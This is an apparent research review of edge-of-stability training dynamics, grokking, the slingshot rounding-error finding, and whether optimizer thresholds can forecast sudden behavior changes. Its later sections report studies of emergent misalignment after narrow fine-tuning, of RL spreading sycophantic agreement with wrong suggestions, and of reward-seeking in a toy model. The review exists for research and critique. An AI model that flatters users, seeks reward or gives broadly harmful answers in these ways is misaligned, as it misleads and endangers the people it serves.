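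The input-outliers are far from their class average, and they are all shifted along the same line. To find out which property matters, the researchers moved each image the same distance in its own random direction. The images were still as far from their class average, but their gradients no longer reinforced one another. The group's influence along the steepest direction fell about tenfold, and most of the trade-off disappeared.

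A second control replaced squared error with cross-entropy, under which an image's gradient vanishes once the network classifies it confidently. The gradient of the input-outliers still pointed along the steepest direction but became tiny. Staying at the edge now favored the mislabeled images instead, whose gradients stayed large because the network's predictions still didn't match their labels. This suggests that a group benefits from training at the edge only if its gradients share a direction and don't vanish during training.

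Shifted images are artificial, and some of their pixel values fall outside the normal range, so Kwag and colleagues also looked for the pattern in ordinary training images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the steepest direction was −0.11 while the sharpness was still rising and 0.39 at the edge of stability. It later fell and turned negative, so unusual images dominate the steepest direction only temporarily.

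The result depends on the setting. In a small ResNet, the mislabeled images benefited most from staying at the edge. On small ImageNet images with two or three classes, the input-outliers still benefited, but with five or ten classes every group did better after the learning rate was halved. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to several steep directions competing. A language model chooses among thousands of possible tokens, so there is little reason to expect the two-class pattern to carry over unchanged. Timing also matters, since the two copies ended up much alike when the split came well after the sharpness had leveled off.

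All of this concerns the training loss. The only evidence about behavior on new images comes from preliminary tests on cats and dogs with a single seed. In those tests, the boundary points were the farthest from their class averages and gained most from training at the edge. The copy at the edge was also better at classifying ambiguous test images that had been altered to mislead it. When the researchers shifted the input-outliers farther, so that they dominated instead of the boundary points, the copy with the halved learning rate was more robust. These results fit the theory, but one seed is not enough to rely on.

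### Threshold neurons

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, work out a case where the oscillation decides whether a network learns a useful feature at all. Each input is a list of d numbers. All of them contain random noise, and one, chosen at random, also carries a signal of +λ or −λ. The network has to report the sign of the signal. It has only three weights:

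f(x) = a⁻ Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ + b) + a⁺ Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + b)

The weight b is a bias, which shifts the point at which each unit switches on. If b is zero and a⁺ = −a⁻, the network adds up its inputs. With d = 200, a signal of 3 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each input, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the sum has the right sign only about 58% of the time. If b is −2, any input between −2 and 2 contributes nothing, which removes about 95% of the noisy inputs. A unit with a negative bias like this is called a threshold neuron.

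In the experiment, the bias started at zero and the network trained on 300 examples by full-batch gradient descent. The bias barely moved at learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss decreased unevenly and the sum a⁻ + a⁺ alternated between positive and negative values. The learning rate times the number of steps was the same in every run, so the larger drop in bias at 0.0025 was not just the result of going farther along the same trajectory.

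To explain this, Ahn and colleagues approximate the early part of training with just two quantities, b and A = d(a⁻ + a⁺). The loss depends on A·g(b), where g(b) is the average output of a unit that receives only noise. It equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, at b = 0 and shrinks as b falls. When A is small, each step gives

Aₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ½ηd²g(b)²) Aₜ

and b decreases whenever A is not zero, whichever sign A has. We can think of A as the position across a valley and b as the position along its floor.

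At a low learning rate, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. A shrinks to zero, and b stops after moving a distance on the order of 1/d². If the multiplier is below −1, A keeps changing sign and growing, and every swing lowers b a little more. This continues until g(b) is small enough to bring the multiplier back above −1. Setting the multiplier to −1 at b = 0 gives the critical learning rate:

η = 4/(d²g(0)²) = 8π/d²

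For d = 200 this is about 0.00063, which is where the transition appeared in the experiment. At a rate of 0.0025, the same formula implies the bias must reach about −0.49 before the oscillation can die out.

The slide resembles the one on the loss l(xy), where oscillation moves two weights toward a flatter minimum. There, all the minima on one hyperbola have the same product xy, so sliding along it doesn't change the network's output. Here, the slide changes b and therefore which inputs the network ignores.

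Ahn and colleagues call this a sharp phase transition, and it is sharp across learning rates. Below 8π/d², the final bias is practically zero in high dimensions, while above it the bias has to fall by an amount that does not shrink as d grows. That amount is zero at the critical rate and increases with the learning rate. Within a single run, the bias falls over many swings, so this model does not imply that a network acquires the feature in one step.

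The proofs cover the two-quantity approximation, and the network is given the relevant coordinates in advance. The researchers also trained a two-layer network that had to learn the coordinates and a ResNet on two classes of CIFAR-10. In both, biases fell while the loss changed unevenly. This is consistent with the mechanism, but a high learning rate changes many things in a ResNet, and the researchers did not isolate the oscillation as the cause.

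### The dispute over sharpness and generalization

A network generalizes if it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Since the 1990s, many researchers have believed that flat minima, where a small shift in the weights hardly changes the loss, generalize better than sharp ones. Their intuition is that a flat solution doesn't depend on fine details of the training set. If they are right, a high learning rate should improve generalization by holding the sharpness down.

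There is evidence that flat minima generalize better. Optimizers designed to find flat regions have improved results on test data, and in some simple models, such as those that recover a matrix from partial measurements, the flattest solution is provably the correct one. However, researchers have also found flat minima that generalize badly and sharp ones that generalize well.

The loss l(xy) shows that sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalizes. Consider a network that multiplies its input by x and y. Minima with the same product xy can differ widely in sharpness, but the network makes identical predictions at all of them and so generalizes equally well.

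Comparing runs at different learning rates also doesn't settle whether flatness itself improves test accuracy, because the learning rate affects more than sharpness. In the threshold-neuron model, a high learning rate produces a flatter solution and better test accuracy, but the accuracy improves because the negative bias filters out noise, which happens to suit that task. Kwag and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagree because the benefit depends on which examples dominate the steepest direction. This explanation is plausible and testable, but their evidence for it is the single-seed test on cats and dogs.

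An unstable optimizer may never settle at a single point in weight space. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for measuring the attractor, the set of points the optimizer keeps visiting, instead of any one point. They estimate the attractor's size from how much one training step stretches or shrinks small displacements in each direction.

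Suppose a step multiplies displacements in three perpendicular directions by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The logarithms are 0.18, −0.11 and −0.69. Adding them from the largest down gives 0.18, then 0.08, then −0.62. The sum stays positive for the first two directions, so the sharpness dimension is 2 plus the fraction 0.08/0.69, or about 2.1. In the full definition, each logarithm is the largest value found anywhere on the attractor, averaged over the randomness of mini-batches.

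Their theorem bounds the largest gap between training and test loss anywhere on the attractor. The main term grows with the square root of the sharpness dimension divided by the number of training examples. Another term measures how strongly the attractor depends on the particular training set. The theorem assumes, among other things, a bounded loss and a smooth update rule. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks, although some of the experiments use them.

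Tuci and colleagues prove something narrower than the explanation they present for why networks trained at the edge generalize. If every direction shrinks, the sharpness dimension is zero and the main term vanishes, so the theorem is no reason to prefer an unstable run to a stable one. They also emphasize that the dimension at the edge is smaller than the number of weights, but this is a weak guarantee for a network with millions of weights, because the dimension could be only slightly smaller.

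In a network of 12,960 weights trained on handwritten digits, with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension tracked the gap between training and test results better than the alternatives tested. The largest stretching factor alone had a weak negative correlation with that gap. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, was then trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text with three optimizers. Under one of them, AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss, meaning that sharper solutions tended to generalize better. Estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimizers.

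These are correlations across a few dozen settings for each optimizer, so they don't show that lowering the sharpness dimension would improve a model. But they are evidence against using the largest eigenvalue as a general guide to how well a network will do on new data.

### The slingshot effect

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, reported an apparent direct link between instability and new ability. They used Adam without weight decay to train a small transformer on division modulo a prime number, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. The network had learned nearly all its training problems by about step 300, but its accuracy on new problems began to improve only after 100,000 steps. Sudden generalization long after a network has fit its training data is called grokking.

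Late in training, the run went through repeated cycles in which the weights of the last layer grew rapidly while the loss stayed close to zero, then the loss spiked and the growth stopped. Accuracy on new problems typically jumped around the time of a spike. Thilak and colleagues drew on edge-of-stability research to propose that the weights grow until the curvature is too high for the optimizer, which then abruptly moves them to a different region of weight space.

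Thilak and colleagues had some evidence for this. The curvature along the optimizer's steps peaked near the spikes. They also varied ε, a small constant that Adam adds to its divisors. A larger ε limits how big the steps can become when gradients are tiny, which makes training more stable. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the spikes disappeared and grokking did not occur, even after 500,000 steps. They said they had no satisfactory theory of the effect. They also found that weight decay produced comparable generalization sooner and without the instability.

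#### A rounding error

The spikes start with rounding. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Cross-entropy training turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. So if the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 16, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, and the gradient for that answer is exactly 0.

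In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this Softmax Collapse and showed that it can prevent grokking. In their runs without weight decay, performance on new problems stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. Replacing softmax with a function that avoids the rounding error let networks grok without weight decay.

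*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to the same error. The rounding doesn't erase the gradients for the wrong answers, because computers represent numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near 1. The gradients for all the answers add up to zero in exact arithmetic, but after the collapse they don't, and the imbalance makes the last layer's average weights and average inputs grow together exponentially.

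The growth eventually pushes some examples back below the cutoff, and their gradients return. By then Adam's divisors are tiny because the gradients have been tiny for so long. The next step is about 50 times as large as the previous one, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

In the decisive test, Liu and colleagues kept the weights in 32-bit precision and computed only the logits and the loss in 64-bit precision, and the spikes vanished. The spikes also vanished when the researchers forced the gradients for the different answers to add up to zero. Neither change would have any effect in exact arithmetic. Both leave the shape and curvature of the loss the same, so an instability caused by curvature should have persisted.

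One narrow network had oscillations early in training and spikes late in the same run. In 64-bit arithmetic, the oscillations remained, as one would expect at the edge of stability, but the spikes disappeared.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the late spikes cannot come from the edge of stability because sharpness approaches zero as a network becomes certain of its answers. This argument is weaker, because Adam's threshold applies to preconditioned sharpness, which can stay high even when sharpness itself is low. The precision tests don't depend on this argument.

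#### Whether the spikes helped

Even if rounding causes the spikes, the spikes might still cause the jumps in accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' division runs, accuracy on new problems rose in steps that coincided with the spikes, and they think each spike may move the network away from a poor solution.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) removed the spikes by rewriting the loss calculation so that the small terms are never added to 1, which eliminates the error at ordinary precision. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks grokked faster without the spikes for all five seeds. Their accuracy on new problems reached 100%, compared with an average of 94% under the standard calculation. On a harder task without weight decay, a single spike cut the standard run's test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected run rose to 85%.

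Barron and colleagues also explain why spikes could have appeared to help in the original experiments. Some networks normalize their signals just before the output layer, so enlarging the earlier weights doesn't change the output but makes each later step smaller relative to the weights. Each spike enlarges the weights and so effectively lowers the learning rate. If this is why spikes help, an experimenter could lower the learning rate directly, without a spike.

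The original case for linking the spikes to grokking rested on matching timing, a plausible mechanism and an intervention, raising ε, that removed both. The case failed because raising ε changes every late step of training. It stops the spikes whether they begin with curvature or with rounding, and it may slow learning for unrelated reasons. Attributing a jump in ability to an optimizer instability requires evidence that the instability has the proposed cause and that the jump goes away when only the instability is removed. In the slingshot case, tests with 64-bit arithmetic ruled out the proposed cause, and networks trained with the corrected loss grokked without spikes.

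## How far optimizer instability is from sudden changes in behavior

Researchers can calculate training's stability threshold in advance, and training produces a model's behavior. A sudden change in behavior, such as a model starting to give harmful advice, might also be a bifurcation that someone could predict by tracking the right number, but the existence of a stability threshold doesn't establish this.

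The first premise holds exactly on a quadratic loss and approximately for much of real training, although some of the language-model runs Cai and colleagues tested were not near their limit. The second premise is also mostly true, since the weights come from training and determine how likely a model is to give each answer to a prompt. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model's behavior can change smoothly during unstable training and suddenly during stable training.

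### Three different systems

To call something a bifurcation, we have to say which system bifurcates. Farid describes a language model as three systems, each with its own unit of time: an optimizer step for training, a layer for a signal passing through the network, and a token for generation. The weights don't change in the last two systems, so both describe the activity of a fixed model. This scheme has no unit of time for behavior across checkpoints.

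| | Weights under an optimizer | Activity of a fixed model | Behavior across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | all the weights, plus any momentum | the network's internal signals, or the text so far | none of its own, only a rate that depends on the weights, such as the share of harmful answers |
| Control parameter | learning rate | the frozen weights, or a setting such as sampling temperature | training data, reward or length of training |
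| Threshold | sharpness of 2/η for plain gradient descent | for a fixed point of a map, a multiplier of size 1 | no general formula |
| Motion beyond it | alternation across a valley, usually bounded | a new resting state, a cycle or a long delay | a jump, an S-shaped rise or a slow drift |

Many different sets of weights give the same rate of harmful answers, so two models that each give harmful answers 5% of the time can respond differently to the same further training. Bifurcation theory applies to systems where a rule determines the next state from the current one. Before applying it to a behavior, researchers would have to show that the behavior follows such a rule, at least approximately.

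Instability in the optimizer can trigger sudden changes in a model's activity or behavior, because each optimizer step changes the map that produces the activity, and the activity produces the behavior. But each of these links needs its own evidence. Behavior can also jump when nothing else is unstable. Suppose a model always gives the higher-scoring of two answers, one of them harmful. If training raises the harmful answer's score from 0.01 below the other's to 0.01 above it, the model goes from never giving the harmful answer to always giving it. If the model instead samples from the softmax probabilities, the same change raises the chance of the harmful answer only from 49.75% to 50.25%.

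### Bounded oscillation and flat directions

If the weights settle into a period-2 orbit and the model gives harmful answers 5% of the time on one side of the valley and 7% on the other, the rate alternates between the two at each step for as long as the orbit lasts. Someone who tests a checkpoint every 1,000 steps sees a constant rate, because 1,000 is even and every checkpoint falls on the same side.

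The network can keep improving while the optimizer is unstable. The central flow of Cohen and colleagues leaves out the oscillation, yet the outputs of their small networks were usually similar under the flow and under gradient descent. The push toward lower sharpness can change what a network learns, as in the branching experiment of Kwag and colleagues, but it acts gradually, even in the three-weight model where the oscillation creates a useful feature.

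A run often reaches the threshold early and then stays close to it for thousands of steps. If a behavior changes suddenly during this period, the sharpness is near 2/η before, during and after the change, so it can't be used to predict when the change will happen.

Sharpness also measures only the curvature of the training loss. Suppose a network with weights x and y outputs xy on its one training input and x on some other input, and the training target is 4. The weights (8, 0.5) and (2, 2) both fit the training data perfectly, but on the other input the first pair outputs 8 and the second outputs 2. They are connected by a curve of perfect solutions, xy = 4. At every point on it, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the curve, so the measured curvature in that direction is zero even though the output on the other input changes.

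If an output above 5 on the other input counts as harmful, the behavior switches at x = 5. The sharpness there is 25.6, a value that has no special role in the training loss and no connection with 2/η. Weight decay, mini-batch noise and self-stabilization can still move the weights along the curve.

This limitation is serious for safety because harmful behavior often appears on inputs unlike the training data. Computing the Hessian on those inputs instead would not locate the optimizer's threshold, which depends on the training loss.

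### Bifurcations in recurrent networks

Bifurcations do occur in the activity of trained networks, and the clearest cases come from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one moment at a time and updates an internal state h by the same rule each time:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, θ)

Here t counts time steps within a task, and the weights θ stay fixed while the network runs. The network can store a memory as a stable fixed point of this map, because the state stays there after the input ends. Training slowly changes θ. When θ passes a critical value, a fixed point can appear, vanish or lose stability, which changes what the network can do.

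Itin reports that Eisenmann and colleagues showed in 2023 that certain bifurcations in the activity of ReLU-based recurrent networks come with exploding or vanishing gradients during training and can explain sudden jumps in the loss. Itin distinguishes these from bifurcations of the optimizer's map.

#### The ghost of a fixed point

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, reduce one kind of sudden learning to a single activity variable κ and a single trainable parameter r:

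dκ/dt = κ² + r

The activity starts at κ = 0. The output has to be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T, and it switches when κ rises past a set level. If r is negative, the equation has two fixed points, and κ moves to the stable one, which is below zero, so the output never switches. At r = 0 the two fixed points merge and disappear, which is a saddle-node bifurcation. If r is slightly above zero, κ keeps rising, but very slowly near where the fixed points used to be. This slow region is the ghost, and κ takes about π/(2√r) to get through it.

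Changing r from −0.0001 to 0.0001 therefore takes the model from never switching to switching after about 157 units of time. Switching at T = 10 requires an r of about 0.025. Each trial in that task lasts 20 units, so no switch is visible until r reaches about 0.006. Even here, where a bifurcation creates the new behavior, that behavior appears only when r is some way past its critical value.

Dinc and colleagues also find a critical learning rate, which falls as a power of the delay. This may be because, by the formula for the switching time, a small error near the correct r shifts the switch by 2T³/π² times as much, so doubling the delay makes the timing eight times as sensitive. Above the critical rate, gradients oscillate or vanish. For instance, an update that makes r clearly negative leaves the output near 0 throughout the trial. If the output is very confident, small changes in r then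 hardly affect the loss, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the model stays stuck on the wrong answer.

The same pattern appeared in recurrent networks trained on working-memory tasks. When the trainable connections had few degrees of freedom, ghosts formed before the abrupt improvements. Adding degrees of freedom made learning more stable, and making the outputs less confident reduced the risk that learning would get stuck.

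#### Why learning speeds up near a bifurcation

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) explains why a change in activity can produce a sudden change in the loss. Near a bifurcation, disturbances to the activity die out slowly, so the effects of a small weight change accumulate. Suppose a weight change adds 1 to the state at every time step. If the network keeps half of the accumulated effect from each step to the next, the total levels off at 2, but if it keeps 99%, the total levels off at 100.

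Near an isolated bifurcation, one direction of activity dominates the gradient. Performance improves quickly on tasks that benefit from movement in that direction, while it stalls or gets worse on others. Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested this in a network that had to learn both a resting state and a cycle. Near isolated bifurcations, their theory correctly predicted the direction of each main change in loss. This is good evidence for a link between bifurcations and sudden changes in performance, but it depends on one event dominating the gradient. As they note, a peak in sensitivity doesn't by itself prove that a bifurcation is occurring.

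Their theory covers five standard bifurcations, including a flip in which the network's activity alternates from one moment to the next while the weights are fixed. In the flip at the edge of stability, the weights themselves alternate from one training step to the next. Halving the learning rate can stop the weights from oscillating, but it has no effect on the activity of a network whose weights are already fixed. A smaller learning rate also doesn't prevent a bifurcation in the activity, since slower training can still reach the same critical weights.

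The two kinds of instability can interact, but in these studies the influence mostly runs from the activity to the optimizer. A bifurcation in the activity can produce very large gradients, which can then destabilize training. The argument about behavior depends on influence in the opposite direction.

#### Transformers

These results are harder to apply to transformers. Farid points out that a transformer has only about 6 to 100 layers, each with its own weights, so a signal does not pass through the same map many times. Generating text does apply the same map repeatedly, but the state is the entire text so far, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state.

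Sharp changes still occur during generation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models, Farid found that coherent text appeared only in a narrow band of sampling temperatures, with repetition below it and incoherence above. Temperature controls how random each choice of token is, and users can change it after training, so this change in behavior does not involve the optimizer. It also has no fixed critical value, because the temperature at which a model escapes a repetition loop falls roughly as 1/ln N, where N is the length of the text. Allowing 10,000 tokens instead of 100 roughly halves that temperature.

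### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that develops after narrow training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated questions. Later that year, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with a very small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, which they linked to an abrupt change in the direction of the adapter's weights.

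Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model. They used 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In some runs they trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In others they started with the safe answers, switched to the risky ones, and returned to the safe ones. At intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

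The model did become misaligned, but Rao and colleagues found no reproducible transition. To detect sudden turns, they measured the displacement from each point in training to the points five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the two displacements is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and 1 if they have doubled back. With the small adapter, the cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. They saw no correlation between the spike and the misalignment scores, but the scores they cite for this appear to come from the larger adapter.

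This measure can also pick up the optimizer's own motion. If the weights alternate between two walls, their positions five steps earlier and five steps later are both on the opposite wall, so the cosine is 1. If the weights jitter at random around one point, the cosine is about 0.5. A spike may therefore mean only that progress has slowed relative to the oscillation or the noise.

Another result was an artifact of the data. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

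These findings show that the transition isn't a reliable feature of emergent misalignment, but they don't prove that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own runs. The new study used one model and mainly one topic, and it tested behavior at only some of the saved checkpoints, which would blur a very brief transition. The cutoff for misaligned answers, on the other hand, can make a gradual change look sudden, since answers whose scores drift from 35 to 25 seem to turn bad all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly showed in 2023 that some apparent jumps in models' abilities become smooth under a continuous metric.

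Neither an abrupt transition nor its absence would show whether the edge of stability is involved. Rao and colleagues did not measure sharpness, and weights can change direction abruptly without the optimizer becoming unstable.

### Grokking and an early threshold

The slingshot explanation of grokking failed after tests traced its spikes to a rounding error. Itin's theory of delayed instability has a reported negative result on grokking, although both phenomena involve a long wait before a sudden change. The theory accurately predicted when a network would leave the valley floor in controlled sweeps, but this success with small displacements of the weights is not evidence that it explains late generalization.

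Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looks for a threshold in a network's internal signals instead. A probe tries to sort these signals into clusters without affecting the network's training. All the clusters start with the same center, and each has a variance of 1/β. They can separate once the signals vary by more than this in their most variable direction, which happens when β exceeds

β_c = 1/λ_max

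where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the signals' covariance matrix. If the largest variance is 4, for example, β_c is 0.25. The ratio β/β_c requires no test questions or labels, so it is the kind of early measurement that forecasting a behavior would need.

When a network learned modular arithmetic, the ratio passed 1 within about 40 training steps, but accuracy on new problems did not begin to improve until more than 8,000 steps later. Across six settings, this delay was proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so doubling the weight decay cut the delay by more than half. With no weight decay, none of three runs made the transition.

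Crossing this threshold is therefore a poor predictor of grokking, because the timing of the change depends on something else. The bifurcation also occurs in the probe's loss. It shows that the network's signals have spread out enough to form clusters, but not that the network or its optimizer has become unstable.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Here researchers have begun to write equations for the behavior itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from an exact identity. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

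ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if the answers that have it gain probability, even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.09 and of every other answer by 0.99. The share of flattering answers rises to 10.9%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the identity on a language model with about half a billion parameters, which answered arithmetic questions that came with suggested answers. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The identity tracked this change closely, but it holds whether a trait spreads slowly or suddenly, so it contains no threshold. It also requires the answer probabilities from after the training step, so it can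 account for a change only after the change has happened.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, by van der Weij and colleagues. The framework is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, and this does not require a critical value.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* does have a boundary. In it, reward-seeking (reasoning about how to earn reward) comes to dominate if training is varied enough, and the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. Researchers could test this prediction, but it comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements of trained systems.

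For forecasting, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the replicator equation from population genetics. The equation uses a behavior's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the behavior occurs. In the simplest case, the log-odds rise at a constant rate proportional to g, the behavior's advantage in reward over the alternatives. Suppose they rise by 0.01 per step, starting when the behavior occurs in one answer in 100,000. The behavior takes about 930 steps to reach 10% of answers, then only about 440 more to reach 90%. On a plot of p, it seems to appear suddenly, even though its log-odds rose steadily.

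This equation has a bifurcation at g = 0. If g is positive, the behavior takes over, and if g is negative, it dies out. But change is slowest near this threshold, because a small g moves the log-odds slowly. The sudden-looking rise in the example therefore comes from the shape of the curve at a fixed positive g, and no parameter crosses a critical value during the rise.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a version of the equation for the reward predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, after its constant was fitted to a single run. The equation forecasts how much reward rises, but not when a particular behavior appears.

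### From small models to large ones

Researchers could apply the optimizer's threshold to larger networks as well as small ones because they had a formula for it and a quantity they could measure in advance. They could adapt the formula, 2/η, to other optimizers and to mini-batches, which let Cai and colleagues look for a stability limit in language models. To predict a behavioral change the same way, we would need a quantity we can measure before the change, a critical value for it, and evidence that larger models change when the quantity reaches that value.

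The closest equivalent so far comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on puzzle games, then used reinforcement learning to study what the models did when a familiar rule stopped working. If the right action was rare, each run learned to use it either everywhere or not at all. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by calculating, before training, the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action wins. At about 35 groups, the odds of success were even.

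Suppose a model tries the right action once in 10,000 attempts and wins whenever it does. A group of 8 attempts then has about a 0.08% chance of including a win, so getting 35 winning groups would take about 44,000 groups. With 64 attempts per group, it would take about 5,500. Someone could use the model's estimated initial rate and the planned training run to work out roughly how likely the behavior was to take off.

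Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the same count worked for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. However, the critical number shifted with the learning rate, optimizer and model size. Researchers would have to measure the figure of 35 again for a much larger model, whereas the threshold of 2/η for plain gradient descent follows directly from the learning rate. The count also gives odds rather than a firm limit, so near the critical number it cannot predict which of two identical-looking runs will succeed.

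The method also works only for behavior that the reward can reinforce directly. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the models were trained on financial advice or computer code but gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Those answers were never part of training, so there were no wins to count.
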